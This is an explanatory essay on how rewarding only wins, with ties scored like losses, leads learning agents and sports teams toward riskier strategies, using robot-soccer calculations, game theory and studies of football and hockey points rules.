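# How win-only rewards push learning agents toward high-variance strategies

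## What a win-only reward measures and what it leaves out

A win-only reward gives 1 for a win and 0 for every other outcome, so a draw, a task stopped in time or an honest "I don't know" scores the same as a defeat. Such rewards occur in sport, pay schemes and the training of artificial agents, and they can lead a player or program to accept a worse average result in return for a better chance of winning.

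A football team that is level going into the last minute can keep its players back to hold the draw, or send them forward, where it may score but is more likely to concede. The team has a reason to defend only if a draw counts for something. Otherwise, conceding leaves it no worse off than drawing, so it might as well attack.

John Tortorella, coach of the Philadelphia Flyers ice hockey team, faced this choice in April 2024. The Flyers stood at 1–1 against the Washington Capitals with about three minutes left, and they needed to win in regulation time to keep their playoff hopes alive. Tortorella took off the goaltender to put on an extra attacker, and Washington's T.J. Oshie shot the puck into the empty net, according to the Associated Press' *Oshie scores game winner into empty net as Capitals make playoffs* (2024). As Tortorella understood the standings, a tie was worth no more than a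 defeat, so there was nothing left for a goaltender to protect. (A result elsewhere had in fact just eliminated the Flyers anyway. Word of it reached Tortorella right after the goal.)

### Agents, policies and expected reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to make such choices by trial and error. In each situation, the agent chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and immediately or later it receives a number, the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. The training algorithm runs the policy many times and shifts it toward the actions that brought more reward. The goal is to maximize the expected reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

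The reward is therefore the agent's only information about what the designer wants. In a game, the agent often receives a reward only at the end, so a single number has to represent everything that happened during play.

*Thresholded Rewards* (McMillen and Veloso, 2007) presents a small model of robot soccer in which the consequences of a win-only reward are easy to compute. At each time step the team picks one of three plays, and the best choice depends on how the designer scores the result. The balanced play gives each side a 5% chance of scoring. The offensive play raises the team's chance to 25% but the opponent's to 50%. The defensive play lowers the chances to 1% for the team and 2% for the opponent.

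### Three values for a tie

Scoring rules can be compared by rescaling them so that a loss is worth 0 and a win is worth 1. The tie value, *d*, is then the reward for a tie or any other safe outcome, meaning one between a win and the worst result. FIDE, the international chess federation, awards one point for a win, half a point for a draw and none for a loss, so *d* = 1/2. Football's group stages award three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss, as U.S. Soccer's *Everything You Need to Know* (2026) sets out for the 2026 World Cup, and dividing by three gives *d* = 1/3. A win-only reward has *d* = 0.

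Many game-playing programs score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A draw is still worth halfway between a loss and a win, as it is in chess. Adding 1 to each reward and dividing by 2 gives the chess scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Every policy's expected reward is converted in the same way, so the best policy remains the best. The same is true of utility functions, the numerical scales economists use to represent preferences. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) describes such a function as fixed only up to affine transformations, meaning that its zero point and unit can be changed. Adding a constant is harmless here because each game gives only one reward. Adding 1 at every move could change which policy is best, because longer games would earn more.

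Suppose now that McMillen and Veloso's team is level with one step to play. The expected reward of each play works out as follows.

| Play | Team scores | Team concedes | Neither | Chess (*d* = 1/2) | Football (*d* = 1/3) | Win-only (*d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.050 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | 97% | 0.495 | 0.333 | 0.010 |

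The balanced play scores well above the offensive one under chess scoring and barely above it under football scoring. Under the win-only rule, the offensive play is worth five times as much as the balanced play, although it is twice as likely to lose the game as to win it. The robots and the odds are the same in all three columns, and how far *d* must fall before the offensive play becomes the better choice depends on those odds.

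A tie's value to the players can differ from the points it earns under the rules. When Austria met Algeria at the 2026 World Cup, each side needed only a draw to advance, and a 3–3 draw sent both through, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Austria Draw with Algeria in World Cup Thriller to Progress* (2026) reports. The draw earned each side a third of the points for a win, but it was as good as a win for reaching the next round, just as a tie in Philadelphia was as bad as a loss. Anyone setting *d* for an agent therefore has to consider what the tie leads to.

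### Variance and recklessness

The mean of a strategy's results is their average, weighted by probability. The variance measures how widely the results spread around the mean. It is the average squared distance from the mean, also weighted by probability. In goals gained or lost over one step, the balanced play has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.10, while the offensive play has a mean of −0.25 and a variance of about 0.69. A high-variance strategy, like the offensive play, has more very good and more very bad outcomes.

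An agent is reckless, as the term is used here, when it accepts a worse average result, by the designer's own valuation, for a higher chance of the rewarded win. High variance alone does not make a strategy a mistake. If the designer of the robot team thinks a draw is worth half a win, the offensive play at level scores gives up an eighth of a win on average (0.375 against 0.5), and an agent that learns it from a win-only reward is reckless. The same play is correct if the designer places no value on draws. Tortorella's gamble looked wild but was not reckless by this definition, at least given what Tortorella knew.

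So recklessness is a mismatch between the reward and the designer's valuation, and nobody can diagnose it from the agent's behavior alone.

### Risk in the reward and risk in the result

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, so it is indifferent to risk in the reward itself. It rates a certain reward of 0 the same as an even chance of 1 or −1 because their means are equal. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* uses this example to motivate methods that prefer the certain option. An ordinary agent may still seek or avoid risk in goals, money or harm, because the reward can be a nonlinear function of those quantities.

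A hypothetical trading agent starts with $100 and receives a reward of 1 if it finishes with at least $120, and 0 otherwise. One plan always finishes with $110. Another has a one-in-four chance of finishing with $120 and otherwise finishes with $60, for an average of $75. The expected reward is 0 for the first plan and 0.25 for the second, so the agent chooses the second and gives up $35 on average, even though it is risk-neutral in its reward.

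A third plan has the same one-in-four chance of $120 but otherwise leaves nothing. Its average is $30, and the standard deviation of its results is twice that of the second plan. Its expected reward is still 0.25, and the variance of the reward is also the same, because a 0-or-1 reward with success probability *p* has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) works this out for language models trained to avoid forbidden content. The variance of the reward depends only on *p*, so it gives no information about how bad the failures are. The same would be true if the failures injured bystanders instead of losing money.

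*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) gives the standard economic account, in which someone who maximizes expected utility is risk-neutral if the utility function is a straight line, risk-averse if it is concave (each further unit adds less), and risk-seeking if it is convex (each further unit adds more). The same shapes appear when the rewards for a one-goal loss, a draw and a one-goal win are plotted at equal distances along a line. The three points lie on a straight line when *d* = 1/2 and form a convex shape when *d* = 1/3. The shape is more sharply convex when *d* = 0, because the step from loss to draw adds nothing and the step from draw to win adds everything. This shape makes a level team under a win-only rule risk-seeking in goals, whether or not the learning algorithm is risk-seeking in reward.

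One might hope to cure this by making the agent averse to risk in its reward. With a reward of 1/0/−1 that does have an effect. A common choice is the exponential utility *u*(*x*) = (1 − e^(−α*x*))/α, where a larger α means more aversion. At α = 1, passing the three rewards through this function and rescaling them raises the tie value from 0.5 to about 0.73, so the agent guards a draw more closely. With a win-only reward the same step achieves nothing. If the agent wins with probability *p*, its expected utility is

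*u*(0) + *p* × [*u*(1) − *u*(0)],

and for any increasing *u* the way to maximize that is to maximize *p*, exactly as before. The scoring rule has already merged the tie with the loss, and no later transformation of the number can separate them again. (This holds as long as the agent treats each game separately. An agent with a utility function over its total from many games could behave differently.)

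### The margin and the tie

A win-only reward ignores the margin of a win or loss and treats a tie the same as a loss. These are separate omissions, though people often conflate them when they criticize the reward as "binary". A rule can ignore the margin and still distinguish a tie from a loss, and this leads to different behavior.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, is a clear example of a program trained with a reward that leaves out only the margin of victory. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes scoring each finished game −1, 0 or +1, so a draw kept its middle value and a crushing win counted the same as a narrow one. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, maximized the probability of winning. That objective didn't need to account for draws, because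 the version of Go it played always produced a winner. The designers changed the objective when they moved to games in which draws are common.

The first effect of leaving the margin out of the reward is careless play. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) observe in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that AlphaZero-style programs often play plainly inferior moves once victory is assured, since a better move would not raise the reward, and that they occasionally lose their advantage as a result. In the paper's test game, a race between two chess kings on a small board with a move limit, agents trained on −1/0/+1 took a long time to unlearn moves that ran the game into the limit against a perfect opponent. This is a surprising failure for a reward that favors winning, and it does not come from risk-taking.

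The same flatness appears outside games wherever a pass mark replaces a graded score. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The natural score is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, from 0 to 1. Some training runs used this full score, and others used only a pass or fail at an overlap of 0.5 or 0.75. All the methods reached an overlap of 0.5 roughly 78% of the time. At stricter thresholds, the pass-or-fail runs leveled off, even with more attempts per training example, while the full-score runs kept improving. The pass-or-fail runs also used a different training method, so the reward alone may not explain the size of the gap, but the direction is what one would expect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states formally that every policy that always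 passes the check earns the maximum reward, whether it repeats one valid answer or spreads its answers over all the valid ones, so a reward-maximizing algorithm has no reason to prefer one such policy to another.

Adding the margin of victory back into the reward does not necessarily make an agent more cautious. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a Go program on a small 9×9 board to maximize the score difference instead of the chance of winning. It lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. Several times, in balanced positions, it tried to enlarge its score when a narrow win was available, and lost the game as a result. The paper tentatively attributes this to the training target. But the program was also weak in general, and stopped improving well short of a comparable program trained on wins and losses, so some of those defeats may only reflect poor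 judgment of the position. Still, a win-only reward encourages more caution in one respect, because it gives an agent no reason to risk a narrow win for a larger one.

At level scores, the danger of a win-only reward comes from the second omission, the difference between a tie and a loss. McMillen and Veloso's scoring rule, 1/0/−1, ignores the margin but still values a tie above a loss. Ignoring the margin is enough to make the best play depend on the score and the clock, but a level team with one step left still chooses the balanced play, as the chess column of the table shows. If a tie is worth the same as a loss and nothing else changes, the team attacks. Like a team one goal down under chess scoring, it has nothing to lose by conceding, because its current result is already worth no more than a loss.

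A win-only reward treats a draw the same as a loss. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Chess scoring gives it 64 points out of 100, while a win-only reward would give it 28, the same as a player who won 28 games and lost the other 72.

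## How the value of a tie decides when a gamble pays

Suppose a player can either take a guaranteed tie or try a gamble that wins with probability *p* and otherwise loses. If a loss is worth 0, a win 1, and a tie *d*, then the gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* on average. So the gamble is the better choice when *p* is greater than *d*.

This rule is a special case of expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains alongside competing theories. Philosophers disagree about whether people should always follow the theory, but standard reinforcement learning agents maximize expected reward, so the rule predicts what a well-trained agent will do either way.

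Under chess scoring, a player should give up a certain draw only for a gamble that wins more than half the time. Under football scoring, the threshold is a third. Under a win-only reward, *d* is 0 and any chance of winning beats a certain draw, so an agent will swap a safe draw for a gamble that loses 999 times in 1,000. If its designer thinks a draw is worth half a win (*d* = 0.5), the designer loses an average of *d* − *p*, or 0.499 of a win, on each swap. This loss grows as the gamble's chance of winning falls.

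### The same scale for any three rewards

Few designers start with numbers between 0 and 1. Any three values for a win, a safe outcome and a loss convert to the scale with one formula:

*d* = (safe − loss) / (win − loss)

Suppose the owner of a hypothetical delivery drone values a completed delivery at 10, a return to base with the parcel at 0 and a crash at −90. Then *d* = 90/100 = 0.9, so in bad weather the drone should continue only if its chance of completing the delivery is above 90%. A reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else sets *d* at 0, so the drone would continue if it had any chance of completing the delivery. The worse the owner considers a crash, the closer the owner's *d* is to 1 and the further it is from the win-only value of 0.

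The formula also shows that punishing losses has the same effect on the best policy as rewarding ties. Starting from a win-only reward, a designer could raise the reward for a tie from 0 to 0.5, or leave it at 0 and lower the reward for a loss from 0 to −1. Either change sets *d* to 1/2, so the best policy is the same. An agent could still learn that policy faster under one reward than the other, because the training algorithm may respond to the size of the numbers.

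In general, a penalty of *k* for losing gives *d* = *k*/(1 + *k*). A penalty of 1 makes a tie worth half a win, and a penalty of 3 makes it worth three quarters. Deducting marks for wrong answers works the same way. Because *d* stays below 1 for any finite penalty, the agent will still accept a gamble if the odds are good enough.

A larger prize for winning has the opposite effect. When football leagues raised a win from two points to three, they left a draw at one point, which cut its value from half a win to a third. Haugen and Heen (2018), in *Point Score Systems and Cooperative Incentives*, argue on these grounds that the rule penalizes draws rather than rewarding attacking football, and that teams may find ways other than attacking to avoid them.

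### One step of robot soccer

Most real choices don't include a certain tie. In McMillen and Veloso's robot-soccer game, every play has some chance of each result, and a level team with one step left has these expected rewards:

- Balanced: 0.05 + 0.90*d*
- Offensive: 0.25 + 0.25*d*
- Defensive: 0.01 + 0.97*d*

Switching from the balanced play to the offensive one adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning and takes 65 from the chance of a tie. The switch pays if 0.20 is more than 0.65*d*, which means *d* must be below about 0.308. Switching from the balanced play to the defensive one gives up 4 points of winning for 7 more points of tying, and pays if *d* is above about 0.571. Between these two values the balanced play is best. (McMillen and Veloso note that their method works for scoring rules other than their own 1/0/−1, and these cutoffs follow from their probabilities.)

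Football awards three points for a win and one for a draw, so a draw is worth one third of a win, just inside the balanced range. The robots would attack only if a win were worth more than 3.25 draws, and they would turn defensive if it were worth less than 1.75.

### Two steps of robot soccer

McMillen and Veloso solve a 120-step game by computer, working backward from the end. The same method works by hand for a two-step game. Their paper does not include this case, so the results below are a new calculation using its probabilities.

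The analysis starts with the last step, where a team one goal ahead can only be hurt by conceding. It therefore chooses the defensive play, which wins 98% of the time and ties the rest. A team one goal behind can at best tie, and the offensive play gives it the best chance of doing so, 25%. A level team follows the one-step cutoffs above.

With *d* = 1/2, then, a one-goal lead going into the last step is worth 0.99, a level score 0.5 and a one-goal deficit 0.125. The balanced play on the first step is worth

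0.05 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.125 ≈ 0.506,

against 0.497 for the defensive play and 0.435 for the offensive one. The team plays balanced and usually draws.

With *d* = 0, the same three positions are worth 0.98, 0.25 and 0. The offensive play is worth 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.3075, compared with 0.274 for the balanced play and 0.252 for the defensive play. The team therefore chooses the offensive play, and does so again if the score is still level.

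| Scoring rule | Play when behind | Win | Tie | Loss | Value if a tie is worth half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (*d* = 1/2) | Offensive | 9.4% | 82.35% | 8.25% | 0.506 |
| Football (*d* = 1/3) | Offensive | 25.75% | 35.5% | 38.75% | 0.435 |
| Win-only (*d* = 0) | Offensive | 30.75% | 19.25% | 50% | 0.404 |
| Win-only (*d* = 0) | Defensive | 30.75% | 7.25% | 62% | 0.344 |

The win-only team wins more than three times as often as the team with chess scoring and loses at least six times as often. A designer who values a tie at half a win would do better with chess scoring.

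Win-only scoring has two rows because the reward does not determine what the team does after it falls behind. The team concedes on the first step in half of all games, and from there it cannot win, so every play is worth 0. If it then attacks, it ties a quarter of those games and loses 50% of games overall, compared with 62% if it defends. McMillen and Veloso's program uses the balanced play when no action can change the reward, which would lead to 60% losses under win-only scoring.

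*Thresholded-Rewards Decision Problems* (McMillen, 2009) calls such positions "don't care" regions. With rewards of 1/0/−1, a trailing team enters one when its deficit exceeds the number of steps left. With a win-only reward, it enters one sooner, when the deficit equals the number of steps left. Training helps little here because it adjusts the policy in the direction of the gradient. *GameSmith* (2026), which trains models on computer-generated games, points out that the expected gradient is zero when every available action leads to the same return. An agent's behavior in a lost position may therefore come from what it learned elsewhere.

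Giving a tie even a tiny value removes the indifference. At any *d* above 0 and below 0.308, the team attacks when it is behind and ends up with the better of the two win-only results, without lowering its chance of winning. It still attacks when the score is level, so most of the extra losses remain.

Under football scoring, where a tie is worth one third of a win, a level team plays balanced with one step left but attacks with two. The extra step raises the tie value below which the team attacks from 0.308 to about 0.349, mainly because a team that concedes early can still equalize. Even in a game this small, the cutoff depends on how many steps are left.

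### When the tie value makes no difference

The expected reward of any action can also be written as

(1 − *d*) × P(win) + *d* × P(not losing).

The tie value thus sets how much weight the agent gives to avoiding defeat relative to winning. The agent only tries to win at *d* = 0 and only tries not to lose at *d* = 1. If one action is best for both goals, it is the right choice at every *d*, and a win-only reward does no harm.

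For example, a team that is one goal up with one step left cannot lose, whichever play it chooses, and the defensive play gives it the highest chance of winning. Both a win-only team and a team with chess scoring would choose that play, but the win-only team has more reason to, because conceding an equalizer loses it the full value of a win instead of half.

The tie value also doesn't matter if no action can lead to a tie, because P(win) and P(not losing) are then equal. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaGo Zero's training games as ending in a score of either −1 or +1. Replacing −1 with 0 would not have changed the best move in any position.

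Sometimes a designer places no value on the middle outcome. McMillen's thesis includes a task from reCAPTCHA, a service that has web users transcribe words from scanned documents. The reward is 1 if the system finishes a whole document by the deadline and 0 otherwise, even if it is one word short. If nobody can use an unfinished document, *d* = 0 accurately describes what the designer wants, and gambling to meet the deadline is reasonable.

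### Two players who both need a win

McMillen and Veloso treat the opposing team as fixed, with odds that don't respond to what the robots do. If the opponent is also an agent with a win-only reward, neither player gets a reward for a tie, so the game is not constant-sum.

In a zero-sum game, the two players' rewards add up to zero in every outcome. Chess scores add up to 1, but subtracting half a point from each player's score makes the total zero without changing the best play. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a tie *d* to each player, the rewards total 1 in a decisive game and 2*d* in a tie, so the totals match only when *d* = 1/2. Under win-only scoring a tie is worth nothing, and both players would be better off tossing a coin for the win than tying.

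Money prizes tend to avoid this problem. Haugen and Heen explain that teams in football's early challenge matches played for a purse and split it if they drew. The total paid out was therefore the same whatever the result, whereas the total number of points awarded for a league match doesn't have to be.

A game with a win-only player is still zero-sum if the two players' tie values add up to 1, because their rewards then have the same total whatever the result. In Armageddon chess, a format for settling tied matches, a draw counts as a win for Black, so White has a tie value of 0 and Black has a tie value of 1. Exactly one player gets the point in each game, so their interests remain completely opposed.

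Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, prove a general version of this. They call a two-player game adversarial if the players' preferences, over gambles as well as certain outcomes, are the reverse of each other, and they show that only zero-sum games and rescaled versions of them qualify. Football scoring fails this definition only because it includes gambles. Two teams rank a win, a draw and a loss in opposite orders, but both prefer a coin toss for three points, worth 1.5 points each on average, to a draw worth one. Win-only scoring fails even without gambles, because turning a tie into a defeat leaves the loser's reward unchanged and gives the opponent the full reward for a win.

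A player can therefore help its opponent without lowering its own reward. The robot team that is one goal behind with one step left will get a reward of 0 whatever it does, but its opponent wins 75% of the time if the team attacks and 99% of the time if it defends. This cannot happen in strictly competitive (adversarial) games. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, note that if one player is indifferent between two outcomes of such a game, the other must be too. The trailing team can help its opponent by defending, and if the two teams will meet again, it may get something in return.

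Another consequence is that the players can get stuck in an outcome that is bad for both. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Apt and Simon give the classic result that all equilibria of a strictly competitive game have the same payoffs. In a match where each side wins half the time if both play openly, and the game is drawn otherwise, chess scoring makes every combination worth half a point to each side. Under win-only scoring, both sides playing openly is an equilibrium worth 1/2 to each. Both playing cautiously is also an equilibrium, worth 0, because a side that opens up alone still draws. Two win-only agents could therefore end up drawing every game, even though the reward seems to encourage the opposite.

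When a tie is worth no more than a loss, players can win more often by coordinating. Abbott, Kane and Valiant's *On the Complexity of Two-Player Win-Lose Games* uses a version of rock–paper–scissors in which a win pays 1 and everything else pays 0. In its only equilibrium, the players choose each move a third of the time, so each wins a third of the games and the remaining third are ties. Suppose a referee picks at random one of the six pairings of moves that produce a winner, and privately tells each player which move to make. Each player now wins half the time. A player told to play rock knows that the opponent has been told to play paper or scissors with equal probability, and no other move would win more often than rock, so neither player gains by ignoring the referee. If a tie were worth half a win, the referee wouldn't raise either player's average payoff, which is already 1/2 when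 they play independently.

Some mathematical guarantees also disappear. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players can see everything, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In other games it can cycle. Finding an equilibrium directly gets harder too. Abbott and colleagues note that linear programming solves constant-sum games efficiently, and they prove that games paying only 0 or 1 are as hard as two-player games in general. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) shows that these games stay hard even when each row and column of the payoff tables has at most three nonzero entries. But both results allow the two players to win together, so they don't settle how hard a contest with a single winner is.

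Haugen and Heen consider football teams that trade wins. Suppose two equally good teams meet twice in a season, each match is equally likely to end in a win, a draw or a loss, and a draw is worth *d* wins. Playing normally, each team expects points worth (2/3)(1 + *d*) wins from the two matches. If they agree to win one each, they get exactly 1. The agreement therefore gains each team (1 − 2*d*)/3, which is zero under chess scoring, a ninth of a win (a third of a point) under football scoring and a third of a win under a win-only rule. Above *d* = 1/2, the teams do better by arranging draws.

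The deal appeals less to a team that is clearly stronger than its rival. Under a win-only rule, the stronger team should refuse once it expects to win more than half of the matches. With football scoring and a quarter of matches drawn, that threshold is about 42%. The deal also requires trust, because the team that gets its win first has an incentive to try to win the return match too. Haugen and Heen avoid this problem by assuming that both teams stick to their choice.

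It is unclear whether teams do this. Haugen and Heen reason that honest teams of similar strength should draw more often, so evenly matched leagues should have more draws. They found no such relationship in 25 European leagues in 2017. They call the data "inconsistent with 'honest' competition", but accept that this does not prove collusion. Even the claim of inconsistency seems too strong, because their estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a draw rate almost eight percentage points higher in the most balanced league than in the least balanced, against an average of about 25%. A sample of this size could easily miss the effect that honest play would produce.

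## What happened when sports changed the value of a draw

Sports leagues sometimes change what a draw is worth and leave the rest of the game almost untouched. Each change is a field test of how the value of a draw affects play, with professional players and detailed records. Football cut the value of a draw from half that of a win to a third. For three seasons in the 1980s, Bulgaria's football league awarded no points for a goalless draw. In 1999, North America's National Hockey League (NHL) began giving teams the same number of points for losing in overtime as for tying.

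### Football's third point

England's league began awarding three points for a win in 1981, while a draw still earned one point and a defeat none. Palacios-Huerta, in *Tras la senda de Galileo*, describes how FIFA adopted the same points system for the 1994 World Cup and extended it to leagues around the world from 1995. FIFA wanted more attacking play and more goals.

Near the end of a match, when one more goal will probably settle it, the extra point changes the stakes as follows.

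| Position | Next goal | Two points for a win | Three points for a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal ahead | Conceding costs | 1 point | 2 points |
| Level | Scoring gains | 1 point | 2 points |
| Level | Conceding costs | 1 point | 1 point |
| One goal behind | Scoring gains | 1 point | 1 point |

Under the old rule, a level team gained as much by scoring as it lost by conceding, so attacking was worthwhile only if it added more to the chance of scoring than to the chance of conceding. With three points for a win, attacking can be worthwhile even if it adds almost twice as much to the chance of conceding as to the chance of scoring.

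The effect in the first row works against FIFA's aim. A team with a late lead has reason to defend under either rule, and the extra point matters here only because defending has drawbacks. It tires players, and a defender who stops an attack with a foul risks a yellow card (a caution) or a red one (a dismissal, which leaves the team a player short). When conceding an equalizer loses a team two points instead of one, the team should be willing to accept more fatigue and a greater risk of cards to prevent it.

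The stage of the match also matters. Brocas and Carrillo's *Do the Three-Point Victory and Golden Goal Rules Make Soccer More Exciting?* models the change as a simple game between two teams. According to *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage* (del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons, 2009), the model predicts that teams will attack more to break a tie late in the match, when the opponent has little time to reply. Weaker teams will defend more at the start, because they would lose that late chance if they fell behind early. Over the whole match, the model predicts more defending. At the same tie value, McMillen and Veloso's robot team reversed the pattern of late attacking, since it attacked with two steps left and held back with one, but its opponent never adjusted its play.

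Teams of different strength should respond differently too. A weak team that would win an open match less than a third of the time still does better with a certain draw, even when a win is worth three points, while the stronger team has more reason to attack it. Guedes and Machado (2002), in *Changing rewards in contests*, predicted that a larger reward for winning would make a clearly weaker team more defensive, and found support for this in Portugal's first division. After the change, betting favorites scored more goals, while underdogs defended more and scored fewer. The combined goal total could therefore show no change even though both groups had responded.

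### Fewer draws, but few extra goals

The broadest studies find that draws became rarer. *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting* (2010) covers 35 countries over 30 years and reports a statistically significant fall in the share of draws and a rise in goals. *Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws* compares the ten seasons before the change with the ten after it in 24 national leagues. Draws fell from 28.7% to 25.4% of matches, about 12 fewer in a 380-match season, and teams scored about 0.18 more goals per match.

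That study also estimated that about 22% of matches would be drawn under either rule if each team scored at a steady rate, set by its own strength and its opponent's, whatever the current score. Actual draws exceeded the estimate by 30% before the change and by 18% after it. The study attributes the surplus to loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Experiments often find that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much. When scores are level, the new rule offers two points for every one at risk, which would not be enough to tempt a team with that degree of loss aversion.

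Loss aversion may well play a part, but a surplus of draws doesn't prove it. A team that cares only about its average points will also protect a draw if attacking would add more than twice as much to its chance of conceding as to its chance of scoring. The steady-rate estimate doesn't account for this caution.

The third point also may not have caused the whole fall in draws. The same study found effects in the expected direction two seasons before the leagues changed their rules. It interprets these as anticipation, but teams had no points to gain by adapting early, and a trend already under way would look the same. In 1995 the European Court of Justice also lifted restrictions on players' movement between clubs, a ruling Palacios-Huerta mentions in a different context. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1995 would count the effects of that ruling as effects of the points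 rule.

England changed its points system 14 years before Spain and Germany. According to del Corral and colleagues, an earlier study by Palacios-Huerta found that the English change affected how much the number of goals per match varied, but not the average. *The Law of Unintended Consequences in Soccer*, which covers European leagues from 1990 to 1997, also finds fewer draws and no more goals. It argues that the extra reward for protecting a lead offset the extra reward for scoring when level. The teams that had relied most on draws changed the most, by attacking more in away games.

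Two studies of Germany's top league, the Bundesliga, disagree about whether the three-point rule reduced draws. Dilger and Geyer, in *Are Three Points for a Win Really Better Than Two?*, compared league matches with matches in the German cup, where there are no league points to win. They found fewer draws and more narrow wins in the league after the rule change. Teams in the lead also played more defensively, with fewer shots at both ends. *Does the three-point rule make soccer more exciting?* (2016) used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at the date of the change. It found no evidence of more decisive games, more goals or smaller winning margins. The only difference it found was that teams losing at half-time scored more in the second half.

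Comparing league with cup football can detect gradual adaptation, provided that the two would otherwise have followed the same trend. Regression discontinuity needs a weaker assumption, but it will miss a response that builds up over several seasons. Both results could therefore arise because managers needed a few years to adjust their tactics, or because the effect was small and the samples varied by chance.

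Even a real fall in draws doesn't necessarily mean that teams attacked more. Shepotylo (2010), in *Three-Point-For-Win in Soccer*, warns that the three-point rule encourages collusion, and teams that trade wins draw less often without taking any risk.

### More shots and more fouls in Spain

The Spanish studies look at what teams did during matches as well as the results. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta used a cup comparison like the German one, following the same teams in a competition whose incentives did not change. They subtracted the change in cup matches from the change in league matches, a method called difference-in-differences, so that a general shift in playing style would cancel out.

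After the change, teams took more shots and won more corners, but they also committed more fouls and received more yellow cards. The number of goals stayed the same. Teams that went ahead used more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. Attendance fell. Economists call efforts to spoil a rival's performance "sabotage". It can increase along with attacking because a late winning goal now gains a level team two points, and a foul that prevents a late equalizer saves a leading team the same two points.

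Del Corral and colleagues criticize Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's choice of seasons, 1994/95 and 1998/99. The gap gave teams time to adapt, but by 1998/99 FIFA had also made a tackle from behind punishable by dismissal. The cup comparison should remove much of this problem, because the laws of the game apply to cup matches too. But the same players appear in both competitions, and if they carried their new league habits into the cup, the method would understate the effect of the points change.

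Del Corral and colleagues instead compared the last Spanish season under the old rule with the first under the new one, counting red cards per match, grouped by the score at the time.

| Position of the penalized team | 1994/95 | 1995/96 |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Behind | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Dismissals nearly doubled among teams in the lead and fell among teams that were behind. The increase is to be expected, because conceding an equalizer now lost a leading team twice as many points. The decrease is less obvious, since an equalizer earns a losing team one point under either rule. Del Corral and colleagues suggest that it happened because a draw became worth less relative to a win.

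These rates are based on small numbers of dismissals. Leading teams had roughly 27 in the first season, when the league had 20 teams and played 380 matches, and roughly 60 in the second, when it had 22 teams and played 462. The pattern held after adjustments for the minute of the match, local rivalries, the teams and the referee. However, the study calculates its margins of error as if each season were a single independent block of data. Two blocks are too few for that method, so the high statistical significance it reports deserves little weight.

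The study also has no comparison with cup matches, so other changes, such as stricter refereeing in the second season, could have raised the total. But stricter refereeing would not easily explain why cards rose for leading teams and fell for losing ones, so this contrast is better evidence for the effect of the third point than the total is. When del Corral and colleagues compared the seasons without regard to the score, they found no significant difference in the chance of a dismissal, because the two effects canceled out.

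### When Bulgaria paid nothing for 0–0

From 1984/85 to 1986/87, Bulgaria's league went further than the three-point rule by giving neither team a point for a 0–0 draw. A win was still worth two points, and a draw with goals was worth one. *Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws* compares these seasons with the seasons before and after.

Goalless draws fell from 8.5% of matches to 2.6%, and average goals per match rose from 2.66 to 3.18. That increase was nearly three times the one that followed the three-point rule elsewhere. It also fits the theory, because a team at 0–0 late in a match had nothing to lose by conceding.

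However, a 1–1 draw still earned each team a point, and 1–1 draws became more common. More open play would explain some of the increase, since a match with more goals has more chances to reach 1–1. But both teams were also better off at 1–1 than at 0–0, so a team that had scored could be less determined to stop the other from scoring, and two teams willing to cooperate could exchange early goals.

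The Bulgarian league later restored the old rule, which makes the evidence stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it still rests on three seasons in one country. The seasons just before and after the experiment also had more goals than any others under the normal rule. Habits formed during the experiment might explain the later season but not the earlier one, so scoring may already have been rising for another reason.

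### Hockey's overtime point

In the NHL, teams that were level after regulation time played up to five minutes of overtime, and the first goal won. A win was worth two points, a tie one and a defeat none. The league thought that teams played too cautiously in overtime because they feared losing the point they already had, as Shmanske and Lowenthal (2007) explain in *Overtime Incentives in the National Hockey League (NHL)*. From the 1999–2000 season, teams that lost in overtime kept that point.

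| How the game ended | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| Win in regulation | 2–0 | 2–0 |
| Win in overtime | 2–0 | 2–1 |
| Tie after overtime | 1–1 | 1–1 |

A team that reached overtime now received two points for winning and one point for either tying or losing. This lowered the tie value in overtime from 1/2 to 0, so those five minutes became a game with a win-only reward.

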